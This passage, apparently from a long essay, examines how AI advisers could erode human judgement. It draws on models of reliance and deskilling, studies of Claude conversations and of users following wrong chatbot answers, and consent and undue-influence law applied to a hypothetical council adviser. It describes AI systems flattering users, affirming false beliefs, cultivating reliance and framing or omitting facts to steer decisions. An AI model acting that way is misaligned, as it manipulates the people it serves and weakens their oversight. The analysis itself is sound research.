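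A memory reset returns reliance to its starting level after a set number of rounds. With the figures above, a reset every 15 rounds removes the incentive to cultivate reliance, but only because reliance grows slowly. If each cultivating message worked ten times as fast, cultivation would be worthwhile even in three-round sessions, and reliance could reach 77% by the end of a 15-round session. Wiping an AI's memory may also leave its users' habits unchanged. Oberman allows for users who still trust the adviser after a reset, and the guarantee for those users starts out lower. Like the cap, a reset can't reverse a contract the council has already signed.

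Both measures have drawbacks, since a cap limits good advice along with bad, and an adviser that forgets everything is less useful. Oberman adds that the people who set and enforce a cap may be taking advice from AI themselves.

### What the model leaves out

The model assumes that a person's values stay the same, so it can't represent the adviser persuading her to prefer the easy task. Oberman leaves changing preferences to future work. The model therefore can't settle the dispute over whether a councillor's wishes in January or in December should count.

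The model also leaves out people who use advice critically. A driver told to leave the main road might infer that there is traffic ahead and choose a different detour, but in the model the driver either obeys or keeps to the original route. Oberman shows that someone who can use messages this way can guarantee at least as much as someone in the model can, so Oberman's limits may overstate that person's loss.

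Bad advice also does not reduce reliance in the model. A real council would probably follow the adviser less after seeing three mains burst that the adviser had called sound. Oberman left this out because he wanted results that hold in the worst case. His model therefore best describes a council that no longer has second opinions or a way to check the adviser's record.

Loss of skill would make things worse, and Oberman acknowledges that neither a cap nor a reset prevents it. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) models this loss with a learner who gains skill by doing tasks, loses it by delegating them, and delegates more whenever the AI's work is better than the learner's own. Depending on the starting point, the learner ends up either fully skilled and delegating nothing, or with no skill and delegating everything.

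The model rates skill from 0 to 1. At its standard settings, someone with a skill of 0.5, working with an AI of equal skill, reaches the bad outcome if they start by delegating more than a third of their tasks. If the AI's skill is 0.8, the threshold falls to about 11%, and possibly lower. A better AI can therefore make the loss of skill more likely, while its help looks worthwhile for longer. Huang and Vishnoi intend the model to show the general pattern and haven't fitted these numbers to real people. If the pattern holds, nobody on the council's staff might be able to write a repair plan without the adviser after some years, even if the council reset it every 15 weeks.

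## What studies of users show about lost judgement

Models of reliance show how people could lose the ability to question an adviser, but not whether they are losing it. Researchers have started to look for this loss in real users by analysing their conversations, giving them wrong answers in experiments, testing their skills without AI and asking them how AI has changed their lives.

### A million and a half conversations

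Sharma and colleagues, two of whom worked at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. To protect users' privacy, AI models did the reading. A small model set aside conversations with no bearing on the question, such as purely technical ones. A larger model then graded the rest from "none" to "severe" for each of the three distortions, in beliefs, value judgements and actions. Anthropic gives these rates in its summary of the study:

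| Distortion | What counted as severe | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The AI confirms a delusion or makes up information | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | The user systematically hands moral judgement to the AI | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

These rates count conversations that could have distorted someone's beliefs, values or actions, whether or not they did. Sharma and colleagues call this "disempowerment potential", and chose to measure it because a transcript rarely shows what a person truly values. They compare it to a visit to the doctor, who controls the prescriptions and much of what the patient knows about the illness. The patient could lose influence, but usually doesn't if the doctor acts as the patient would want. Similarly, someone who asked an adviser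 to settle every moral question would get a severe grade for value judgements, even if the adviser was excellent.

The researchers checked the model's grades against human ratings. More than 95% were within one level of the human's grade, and the first filter kept almost 90% of the conversations that mattered. But the scale has only four levels, so a model that confused "moderate" with "severe" would still be within one level. Severe cases are also rare, so even a small error rate could distort the count. If the model wrongly graded one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe for beliefs, those mistakes would make up about two-thirds of the severe cases in the first row.

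The rates are also per conversation, not per person. If every conversation carried the same risk, someone who had 300 conversations a year would have about a one in five chance that at least one of them had severe potential to distort beliefs. More likely, a small number of people have many such conversations. The study's data can't distinguish between these possibilities because each conversation was analyzed separately.

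### Where the risk is higher

About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one distortion. The figure was about 5% for health and for society and culture, and below 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of all use. In Anthropic's chart, the figure is about 3% for legal and government matters, the category closest to the water council's business.

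Higher grades were also more common when users seemed vulnerable, attached to the AI, dependent on it or inclined to treat it as an authority. About one in 300 conversations showed signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis.

In most of the worrying conversations, users asked for what the AI gave them. They asked whether they were in the wrong, whether a partner was manipulating them, or exactly what to write, and they rarely objected to the answer. Users' beliefs usually became distorted because the AI agreed too eagerly with their own theories, and seldom because it made something up. The AI was more like the flattering adviser that tells each council what it wants to hear than like an adviser with its own aim.

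Some transcripts contained signs of actual harm. The rates imply that users seemed to have adopted a false belief in about 720 of the 1.5 million conversations, and to have acted against their own values in about 270. Some users came back to say they regretted sending a partner or relative a message that the AI wrote, and the researchers' summaries of these cases include the phrase "it wasn't me".

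They found no such signs for value judgements, though this is the distortion a transcript is least likely to reveal. Someone who sends a bad message may regret it soon after seeing the reply, but someone whose priorities have changed will judge the result by the new priorities and may have nothing to regret. Even people who regret what they did may never tell the AI.

### Riskier conversations, better ratings

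Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations only for a limited time, so the researchers looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The share with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%.

The share also grew within the riskiest subjects, so a shift toward more personal subjects can't fully explain the rise. The rise roughly coincided with the release of new Claude models, but it was gradual, and the researchers don't attribute it to any one cause. Users may have become more willing to confide in an AI. People may also have sent in fewer complaints about basic mistakes as the models made fewer of them, which would make personal conversations a larger share of the sample. Anthropic says its models have become less sycophantic from one generation to the next,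 so flattery alone is unlikely to explain the trend.

Users gave above-average ratings to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. Their ratings were below average when there were signs that they had acted against their values or adopted a value judgement that wasn't theirs, but still above average when they seemed to have adopted a false belief. A company that relied on ratings to find harmful conversations would therefore miss many of the most thoroughly misled users.

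The researchers also tested a model of the kind developers use to score answers during training. They gave it up to 32 possible replies to each of 360 prompts written to tempt an assistant into taking over someone's judgement. Choosing the replies it scored highest did not much change how common disempowering answers were. Training an assistant with such a model would probably not make this problem much worse, but it wouldn't fix it either.

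Developers could also test assistants directly. Sharma and colleagues mention a 2025 benchmark by Sturgeon and colleagues that measures how often an assistant's behaviour supports human agency. With a benchmark, developers can give every assistant the same requests, which isn't possible in real conversations. But the benchmark doesn't measure how users respond, and the same reply might lead one user to think again and another to obey.

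### Following a wrong answer

Experiments can show what users would have decided by themselves, which transcripts can't. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny. They distinguish this from using a calculator, where the person hands over one step but stays in charge of the reasoning.

Participants worked on puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. In the first experiment, 121 people worked on seven puzzles alone and 238 could consult a chatbot. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong one to others, at random, with a confident explanation either way.

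People working alone got 45.8% of the puzzles right. People who could consult a chatbot got 71.0% right when its answer was correct and 31.5% when it was wrong. They consulted it on just over half the puzzles. When they did and its answer was wrong, they followed it 79.8% of the time.

That last figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because many people would have given the tempting wrong answer anyway. The drop from 45.8% to 31.5% is a fairer measure, although it includes puzzles on which nobody asked for help. Among people who asked and got a wrong answer, at most about a fifth can have given the right one.

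Even so, the chatbot helped on average. It was right about half the time, so the two results average out to about 51%, which is better than people did alone. If people had behaved the same way whatever its error rate, they would have gained from any chatbot that was right more than about 36% of the time. Following it was therefore reasonable for someone who was bad at these puzzles, even though it led to some avoidable mistakes.

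The chatbot distorted people's sense of how well they were doing. Average confidence was 77% with the chatbot and 65% without it, and confidence didn't clearly fall as the number of wrong answers rose. People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow bad advice, and those who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to.

Two further experiments brought the total to 1,372 people. A 30-second time limit lowered accuracy but didn't clearly change how well people told good advice from bad. In the last experiment, people could earn money for correct answers and learned after each answer whether they had been right. Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026) reports that the money and feedback made them far more likely to reject wrong advice, though wrong advice still lowered their accuracy. The council would get little feedback of this kind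 on the water contract.

Experts don't always defer to AI, and sometimes they would do better to defer more. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a randomised trial in which doctors worked through written cases. Doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could be due to chance, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The doctors kept their independence but seem to have made poor use of a tool that was better at the task than they were. In another trial that Sánchez covers, wrong advice from an AI still misled doctors trained in its limits.

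### Doctors working without their AI

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined whether 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres lost skill after they began working with AI. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, the centres introduced an AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen. They switched it on for some days and off for others, so the same doctors still did some examinations without it.

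In the three months before they began using the AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without it, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). This may be because doctors search less actively once they are used to a system that marks the screen. An earlier study found that doctors' eyes moved less when such a system was running.

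This was an observational study, so something other than the AI may have caused the drop. The later patients were slightly younger, which makes adenomas less likely, but more of them were men, who are more likely to have adenomas. The researchers adjusted for age and sex and still found a clear drop. In a review for the American College of Gastroenterology, Zhou (2025), *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, warns that other differences between the patients probably remain, and notes that the study didn't report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which could greatly affect what they found. The rate of advanced adenomas hardly changed, so the doctors may mainly have missed less dangerous growths.

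A prospective Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. The researchers counted patients with at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
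|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's detection rate after the AI differed significantly from its rate before. Three of the less experienced doctors did very few examinations in the final phase, so the trial could have missed a modest change in that group. For the experienced doctors, the results make a lasting drop as large as the Polish one unlikely. But the AI hadn't improved their detection, so they may never have relied on it much.

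Pedersen and colleagues point out that the two studies measured different things. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Both results could be right if doctors lose the habit of searching while they have the AI and regain it once the AI is gone. A hospital could then restore the skill by switching the AI off from time to time. That might not work for people who never learned the skill, and neither study included complete beginners.

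### Users who feel more capable

Many people who use AI every day say it has given them more control over their lives. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore. Google, which makes one of the chatbots, funded the work. Between April and July 2025, the researchers collected video diaries, interviewed people for about two hours each in their homes and offices, and spoke to 12 again later. In each country they also interviewed four participants together with a friend or relative, to see whether their accounts matched.

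Participants most often reported a stronger sense of agency. Charmaine, in Singapore, believed that AI help with emails and meetings had won her more respect from colleagues and higher pay. Koh, also in Singapore, had known nothing about support for his autistic son, and could now ask clinicians better questions. In such cases, the AI seems to have given people more effective influence, including over experts they depended on.

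Mistakes rarely put these users off. Rhonda, a business owner in the United States, waited for a chatbot to make a presentation for investors, learned ten hours before the meeting that it had failed, and made the presentation herself. She kept using the chatbot because she felt it had helped her in the rest of her life, including in leaving a religious cult. Her case counts against the hope that people will stop relying on an adviser once it fails them, although she did at least know that it had failed.

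People with unstable lives tended to report the largest gains from AI and to use it for more intimate matters. Some participants with settled lives and firm confidence in their own judgement noticed no gain. Lila, who doubted her own writing, kept revising the same emails with ChatGPT and then blamed herself for wasting time. Others worried about becoming dependent or losing their mental sharpness, but didn't plan to change how they used AI. Few felt more able to influence governments, the job market or AI.

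### Whether feeling in control is evidence of it

A person's sense of agency is evidence against hidden disempowerment only if people who have lost influence are less likely to report having one. Suppose 80% of users who had gained influence said so, and 70% of users whom an AI had steered without their noticing also said they had gained influence. If the two groups were the same size, a user who reported a gain would have a 53% chance of having really gained, compared with 50% for a user chosen at random. These percentages are invented, but Shaw and Nave's participants became more confident when using a chatbot that was often wrong, and Claude users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs still liked the conversations. Both results suggest that the two groups would give similar reports.

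Researchers would still be wrong to dismiss what users say. Some gains are easy to check. One participant fixed a door after ChatGPT identified a part from a photograph, and Charmaine's employer could confirm her pay. People also know things about their own aims that no transcript contains. A researcher who treated every satisfied user as deceived would be making the mistake that Polsby attributed to theorists of "real" interests.

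The hardest cases are decisions that change how someone lives. One of Beacock and colleagues' participants counted leaving an unfaithful boyfriend among the benefits of using AI. Sharma and colleagues describe conversations in which an AI called a partner "toxic" or "manipulative" and the user ended the relationship because of it. They class these conversations as carrying a severe risk of distorted value judgement. The same breakup might be recorded as a gain in agency in an interview with the user and classified as a loss by a model grading the transcript. Neither method would establish whether the AI had helped the user act on a settled wish or had supplied the wish. That would require a record of what the user wanted before the conversations began and, ideally, the view of someone who knew both partners.

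Beacock and colleagues accept that some of the gains may be illusory, or may reduce what people can do later. They also chose enthusiastic users, so people who had given up AI because it made them feel less capable would not have been in the study.

### How close these findings come to nominal control

A bad decision isn't enough to show that someone's control is nominal. Someone who sends a clumsy message drafted by an AI has made an ordinary mistake that they could also have made with a friend's draft. Using AI to finish work sooner and take a longer lunch is a convenience. Sharma and colleagues likewise don't count losing a skill as disempowering if the person can still see the world accurately and act on their values, as when sailors who use satellite navigation forget how to steer by the stars.

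Some of the Claude conversations come closer to showing lost judgement. In one group, users asked what to write to a romantic interest over 50 to 100 or more exchanges. They seemed to send the AI's words with little or no change, then returned for the next instruction. Their wishes still mattered, because they chose whom to pursue, but their judgement about how to do it had little effect.

Shaw and Nave's first experiment gives the clearest causal evidence that an adviser can displace judgement. The participants were free to reject every answer, yet a random choice they couldn't see changed their accuracy by almost 40 percentage points. But they had no personal stake in questions such as the price of an imaginary ball, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would give up their wishes as readily as they gave up their own calculations.

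The colonoscopy studies concern what doctors could still do without AI, which is close to what Oberman calls a person's guarantee. If AI caused the whole drop in the Polish study, it reduced the doctors' unaided detection rate by about a fifth, even if they found more adenomas with its help. These doctors could still overrule the AI, but would be less likely to notice a growth that it had missed.

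None of these studies compared people who had wanted different things before they consulted an AI. Researchers could ask volunteers who were thinking of changing jobs to write down which way they leaned, then randomly give them either an assistant that favoured staying or an even-handed one. If those who had wanted to leave and those who had wanted to stay made the same choice with the first assistant but not with the second, that would be direct evidence of nominal control. The experiment would be hard to run ethically, because the researchers would need the volunteers' consent to being steered on a decision that mattered to them, and volunteers who knew which way the assistant leaned would probably be harder to steer.

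## What informed consent in medicine and law offers as a model

Anyone who ran that experiment would first need the volunteers' informed consent, which is valid because the person giving it knows what matters, understands it, is competent and chooses freely. Courts have been deciding for more than a century when a patient's agreement falls short of this standard. A separate doctrine, undue influence, covers people who sign because they trust someone who abuses that trust. In both kinds of case, a judge may have a valid signature and still need to find out whether the signer made a real choice, and the council's vote raises the same problem.

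### How doctors came to owe patients an explanation

Mary Schloendorff entered New York Hospital in January 1908 with a stomach complaint. By her account, she agreed to let doctors examine a lump while she was under ether, but told several staff members not to operate. A surgeon removed the tumour anyway. She developed gangrene and lost some of her fingers. In *Schloendorff v. The Society of the New York Hospital* (1914), the New York Court of Appeals said that adults of sound mind have a right to decide what happens to their bodies, and that a surgeon who operates without consent commits an assault. She still lost, because the hospital wasn't liable for what its surgeons did. The LSU Law Center points out that the judge, Benjamin Cardozo, was not yet requiring informed consent, so a patient's simple agreement would have been enough.

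After the Second World War, the American judges who tried Nazi doctors for experiments on prisoners set a fuller standard for consent. *The Nuremberg Code* requires research subjects to have legal capacity, to be free from force, fraud, deceit, duress and "over-reaching", and to know and comprehend enough to make "an understanding and enlightened decision".

American courts moved towards a similar standard for ordinary treatment. Jerry Canterbury was a 19-year-old FBI clerk with back pain when William Spence operated on his spine in 1959. Spence didn't mention that about 1% of such operations lead to paralysis, and told Canterbury's mother that the operation was no more serious than any other. The next day Canterbury fell from his hospital bed, and within hours he was paralysed from the waist down. Spence testified that warning patients was bad practice because it might put them off surgery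 they needed.

In *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), the D.C. Circuit held that a doctor must disclose a risk if a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to attach significance to it, whether or not doctors customarily do so. The doctor must also describe the alternatives and what will probably happen without treatment. The court allowed doctors to withhold information in an emergency or when disclosure would seriously harm the patient, but not merely because the patient might then refuse treatment.

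The UK reached much the same position in 2015. Nadine Montgomery was small and had diabetes, which gave her a 9% to 10% chance that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during birth. Her obstetrician, Dina McLellan, didn't tell her. McLellan thought serious harm to the baby was very unlikely, and said that if she mentioned the risk, most women would ask for a caesarean, which she considered against their interests. The baby's shoulders did get stuck, and he was deprived of oxygen during the 12 minutes it took to deliver him. He has cerebral palsy.

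The UK Supreme Court found for the mother in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). It adopted a test like the American one and added a rule from Australian law that doctors must also disclose a risk if they know, or should know, that this particular patient would care about it. Doctors can't meet this duty by "bombarding the patient with technical information" or by routinely collecting signatures.

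The lower courts had held that a warning would have made no difference, because Montgomery would not have chosen a caesarean. The Supreme Court concluded the opposite from McLellan's own evidence. She had withheld the warning because she expected it to change Montgomery's decision, so she could hardly deny that it mattered. An adviser that left out a figure to avoid losing the council's vote would be in the same position, though somebody would first have to discover why it had left the figure out.

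### Real consent and consent that satisfies the rules

Lawyers and ethicists usually divide informed consent into five elements: disclosure, understanding, voluntariness, competence and the consent itself. Faden and Beauchamp (1986), in *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence*, argue that this list describes what institutions check more than what consent is. For example, a surgeon who needs an operation may already understand it fully without any disclosure.

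*A History and Theory of Informed Consent*, by Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp, distinguishes two meanings of informed consent. In the first, it is an autonomous authorisation. The patient substantially understands the proposal, is substantially free from control by others, and intentionally gives a professional permission to go ahead. In the second, it is whatever satisfies the rules of the hospital or the law. Faden and Beauchamp call this "effective consent" because it has legal effect, which makes it closer to formal authority than to effective influence.

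Autonomous authorisation and legally valid consent can each exist without the other. In one example, 19-year-old Carol gives a kidney to her injured twin after years of thinking about it and long talks with the doctors. Her authorisation is autonomous, but it has no legal force because patients in her state can't consent to surgery until they are 21. Conversely, under a North Carolina statute, a signed form was valid if a reasonable person would have understood the explanation, even if the patient hadn't.

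Authorising something also takes more than going along with it. A child who submits to a spanking from the school principal hasn't given permission for it. A patient who agrees because the doctor seems to be in charge may also be merely submitting, and so may a councillor who votes yes because the council normally ends its meetings by adopting the adviser's recommendation.

Faden and Beauchamp would judge consent rules by their results. One set is better than another if it mistakenly blocks fewer autonomous authorisations and accepts fewer signatures given without a real choice. They also consider the burdens that rules impose. A compulsory month's wait before the water vote might expose some manipulation, but it would also delay an urgent contract that the council had properly understood.

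### How much patients understand

In an American survey that Faden and Beauchamp cite, 21% of the public said they had no understanding of the term "informed consent". One of the most common answers was that it means letting the doctor do whatever the doctor thinks best. People in clinical trials seem to do better, though not well. Nguyen Thanh Tam and colleagues pooled 103 studies in 2015 and estimated that 76% of participants understood that they could withdraw at any time, but only 55% could name at least one risk and 52% understood that chance would decide which treatment they got.

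Wording can sway even people who understand the figures. In 1982, Barbara McNeil and colleagues asked patients, students and doctors to choose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. Surgery gave a better chance of surviving five years but killed some patients straight away. When the researchers presented the figures as chances of living, 18% chose radiation, compared with 44% when they presented the same figures as chances of dying. The wording affected doctors at least as much as patients. Both versions were accurate, so an adviser could comply with a rule requiring accurate disclosure and still pick the wording that suited its own ends.

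Bromwich and Millum (2013) argue that consent can be valid even if the person doesn't understand everything the other side ought to disclose. If valid consent required full understanding, much medical treatment would be unlawful. Their view separates the duty to disclose from the conditions for valid consent. The adviser would be at fault for hiding the operator's disconnection figures, but the contract wouldn't be void merely because a councillor had skipped an appendix. *The Fair Transaction Model of Informed Consent* (2011) goes further and rejects the view that consent to research is valid only if it is an autonomous authorisation.

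### O'Neill's more modest purpose

The philosopher Onora O'Neill, in *Some limits of informed consent*, also doubts that consent procedures protect autonomy. Writers disagree about what autonomy is, and the procedures protect timid and conventional choices just as much as bold, reflective ones. She thinks their real value is to give reasonable assurance that nobody has deceived or coerced the patient.

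She also argues that people consent to a proposal under a particular description, and that their consent doesn't cover everything the proposal implies. At Alder Hey, a hospital in Liverpool, some parents agreed to the removal of tissue from their dead children and later learned that doctors had taken whole organs. Organs are made of tissue, but O'Neill thinks the parents were right to say they had never agreed to this. Consent also doesn't cover consequences a person doesn't foresee. A council that approves "automated pump management" hasn't thereby agreed to the loss of every engineer who could run the pumps by hand.

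Longer forms wouldn't solve this, because any description can include more detail. O'Neill had already warned in *Informed Consent and Genetic Information* (2001) that medical information was outgrowing what even scientifically trained people could take in. She proposes giving people a limited amount of accurate information, an easy way to get more, and an easy way to withdraw. Patients can then check for deception by asking for more detail, and for coercion by stopping the treatment.

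Wilson (*Is respect for autonomy defensible?*, 2007) agrees that O'Neill has found a serious problem in medical ethics but considers her solution inadequate. Her solution also leaves a gap for the council, because an adviser could change what the members want without deceiving or coercing anyone. In her earlier paper, O'Neill does recognise subtler ways of manipulating choice. She adds that people may fail to object because they have adapted their wants or know they would suffer for dissenting, so their silence is poor evidence of consent. On that view, the members who stopped asking about public repair had not agreed to give it up.

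### When trust shifts the burden of proof

The law of undue influence starts with the relationship between two people, whereas consent law starts with the information. The leading modern English case on undue influence is the House of Lords' *Royal Bank of Scotland v Etridge* (2001), which decided eight appeals together. In each, a wife had put up her share of the family home as security for her husband's business debts, and later said he had used undue influence to get her signature.

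English judges have asked since at least 1807 "how the intention was produced". One answer is pressure, such as an unlawful threat. Another is abuse of trust, in which someone takes advantage of a person who has come to rely on them and tends to agree to whatever they propose. Nobody has to prove a particular act of persuasion in such a case. The council's relationship with its adviser could fit this description after a year.

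A claimant who alleges undue influence normally has to prove it. But the other party usually has to answer if there is evidence that she trusted him with her affairs and that the transaction "calls for explanation", because the ordinary motives of people in that relationship don't readily account for it. The court may then infer undue influence unless he offers a satisfactory explanation. Lord Nicholls observed that without the second condition, the law would have to treat a child's Christmas present to a parent as suspect.

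An example with invented figures shows why the court waits for an explanation. Suppose 100 of 10,000 trusted advisers abuse their position, and that half of the abusers and 1% of the honest advisers make a strange transaction. That makes 50 abusers and 99 honest advisers, so only about a third of the strange transactions involve abuse. Now suppose 80% of those honest advisers can explain the transaction satisfactorily, but only 10% of the abusers can. The unexplained transactions come from 45 abusers and about 20 honest advisers, so if the court infers abuse from them, it will be right about 69% of the time.

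For some relationships, including doctor and patient or solicitor and client, the law assumes that one party has influence over the other, and the complainant only has to point to a transaction that needs explaining. The law does not make this assumption for husband and wife. Lawmakers could extend it to commercial AI advisers and their users, so that a council wouldn't have to prove how much it had come to trust one.

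English law has a stricter rule for wills. A judge said in 1868 that a person making a will "may be led but not driven", so a challenger has to prove coercion, and a relationship of trust doesn't shift the burden. But if the person who drafted the will benefits from it, the court is suspicious and wants evidence that the dead person knew and approved of its contents. A similar demand for evidence would suit a council whose adviser drafts a motion that enriches the adviser's maker.

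### A thin view of people's interests

Judges can apply this doctrine without deciding what is good for the person who signed. The House of Lords confirmed that the transaction need not have harmed her, though few people go to court over one that didn't. The court also doesn't choose a better contract for her. It only asks whether the transaction is odd enough to need an explanation. To answer that, judges need some idea of how people usually behave, but they don't have to decide whether jobs matter more than water bills.

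That makes the doctrine easier to use than a definition of manipulation that depends on the councillor's true values, but the doctrine still depends on a view of what is normal. The Lords did not think a wife's guarantee was suspicious in itself, because couples usually share their fortunes and a wife may have good reasons to support her husband's business. Judges knew enough about marriage to say so, but nobody has comparable experience of cities handing their waterworks to AI systems. If every city did so on similar advice, the handover might look ordinary and so not call for an explanation.

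### What independent advice has to achieve

Banks usually protected themselves by asking a solicitor to confirm that he had explained the documents to the wife. Lawyers for the wives called this system a charade, because the advice was often perfunctory and everyone knew it. The Lords therefore set out a minimum. The solicitor should:

- see the wife face to face, without her husband, and explain in plain language that she could lose her home or go bankrupt;
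- go through the size of the debt, the terms of the loan and the bank's power to change them;
- make clear that the decision is hers alone;
- ask whether she wants to proceed, or would like him to negotiate better terms.

The bank must send the solicitor the financial facts. It must also tell the wife that the purpose of the solicitor's confirmation is to prevent her from later disputing that the documents bind her.

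A solicitor can advise a wife properly without approving of the guarantee she wants to sign. She may have her own reasons for signing a foolish one, and the solicitor should refuse to act only if she is obviously being grievously wronged. Even after taking advice, she may understand the transaction fully and still be acting under her husband's influence. The court decides, as a question of fact, whether the advice had "an emancipating effect".

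The Lords accepted that their rules would reduce improper pressure without eliminating it. They also wanted banks to be able to rely on a signature, since otherwise couples couldn't borrow against their homes. Independent advice therefore has a drawback for the person who receives it. Once a solicitor has confirmed that he advised the wife, she will usually find it hard to escape the contract, even if he advised her badly. A council that hired a second adviser only as a formality could end up worse protected than one that hired none.

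### The council's vote, element by element

A duty to disclose would rule out much of what the adviser might do. Under *Montgomery*, the adviser would have to mention that the operator would cut off 600 households, at least to a councillor it knew to be worried about disconnections. Doctors must also describe reasonable alternatives, so the adviser couldn't leave public repair off the list. The pilot in the newest district is harder to address, because the adviser reported its results in full. A court could treat the weakness of the test as a material fact, and the adviser would then have to say that three in seven bad operators would have passed.

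To meet the duty to consider the particular patient, the adviser has to learn what each councillor cares about, which is also what it would need to know to manipulate her.

The council could check understanding by having members explain, without the adviser's help, what the contract allows the operator to do and how the city could end it. Faden and Beauchamp treat competence as the ability to perform a particular task, so a council might be competent to set water prices but no longer competent to judge a contract for the pumps. If years of advice had caused that, giving the council an engineer would be better than applying a strict competence test, which would take the decision away from the people whose skill the adviser had eroded.

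The doctrine of undue influence is a stricter test of voluntariness than consent law usually applies, because it covers how the members came to agree, possibly as far back as January. The test for authorisation is whether they meant to give the operator power or simply followed the usual routine. Faden and Beauchamp add that it doesn't matter who drafted the proposal that a patient authorises. That is reasonable in a hospital, where the patient gives or refuses permission for one treatment, but much less safe in a council, where the order of the votes can determine the result. Their requirement that the person be substantially free from control by others might still cover an adviser that arranged the agenda.

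### Where the comparison breaks down

A doctor knows far more than a patient, and the D.C. Circuit called the patient's dependence on the doctor for information "well-nigh abject". But a patient can consult another doctor, and a court can hear testimony from other doctors. The UK Supreme Court noted that patients could now easily inform themselves through the internet and support groups. These checks weaken if the other doctors and the websites all rely on the same AI.

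Shifting the burden of proof also assumes that honest people can explain themselves better than dishonest ones. AI systems are very good at producing explanations. In the invented example, suppose the abusers could satisfy the court 80% of the time, as the honest advisers can. Forty of the 50 abusers would escape, and two-thirds of the advisers left without a good explanation would be honest. A court would then have to rely on records the adviser couldn't write for itself, such as the raw pilot data.

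The adviser might also supply the independent advice. In *Etridge*, the Lords allowed the husband's solicitor to advise the wife too, mainly because a second solicitor would cost more and she might prefer one she knew. They relied on him owing his duties to her alone when he advised her, and having to withdraw if other interests interfered. An AI has no professional licence to lose, and a second AI is cheap, so cost is not a good reason to rely on the first. The council should therefore insist on a second AI from a different company, with direct access to the data, and consult it where the first adviser can't read the conversation. Even then the two might share the same errors, so a human engineer would still be worth paying for.

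Because the council takes advice every week, rather than once as with surgery, O'Neill's right to withdraw suits it better than a single signature does. A cancellation clause would give the council a similar right. But O'Neill accepts that some consent can't be reversed, as when a surgeon removes an appendix. The council's right to cancel would likewise be little use once the city had lost the staff who could take over the pumps.

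People also have to want to use the right. In *Allcard v Skinner*, an English case of 1887, a woman had joined a religious sisterhood, promised obedience and given the sisterhood almost all her property. She left, but didn't ask for the property back until about six years later. The Court of Appeal thought she could have reclaimed what remained if she had acted promptly, but most of the judges held that she had waited too long. She was free of the sisterhood's influence only once she left, and a council whose wants have changed may never reach that point. A time limit that started only when the council stopped using the adviser would help, as would letting residents bring the claim.

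Finally, patients consent to treatment of their own bodies. O'Neill points out that consent can't settle public policy, such as the purity of water, because a city can't adjust its supply to each resident's choice. A council's majority vote binds members who voted against it and residents nobody asked. Since the adviser could tell members different things in private, a council could require it to record everything it tells one member in a file that all of them can read. In medicine, such a file would be unnecessary and would normally be forbidden as a breach of confidence.

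### Letting an AI ask for consent

Some hospitals may soon face the council's problem too, because an AI could conduct the conversation in which a patient agrees to treatment. Jemima Allen and colleagues discussed this hypothetical "Consent-GPT" in a 2024 paper. Surgeons already hand many of these conversations to junior doctors, who may be rushed or know little about the operation. An AI would have unlimited time for questions. But patients might click through the conversation as they do with website terms, and it might be unclear who was responsible for a mistake.

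Early evidence suggests that software can at least provide the information patients need for consent. In 2023, Hannah Decker and colleagues compared consent documents for six common operations. Those written by a chatbot were easier to read than the surgeons' own and described the benefits and alternatives more fully, but were no better on the risks. In a 2024 trial with more than 3,000 American patients, Kimberly Kaphingst and colleagues found that similar numbers completed counselling before a genetic test for cancer risk whether they were offered a scripted chatbot or ordinary care. These studies measured the quality of documents and the uptake of counselling, so neither shows that patients who talk to an AI make choices that better reflect what they want.

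A hospital that trained its AI on signed forms or patient satisfaction would be using an approval-based objective, with its risks. It could instead reward correct answers on a later test of understanding, but McNeil's experiment suggests that a patient could pass such a test and still be swayed by the wording. Before using the system, the hospital could run Turner's test on simulated patients and check that those with good reason to refuse surgery still refused it.
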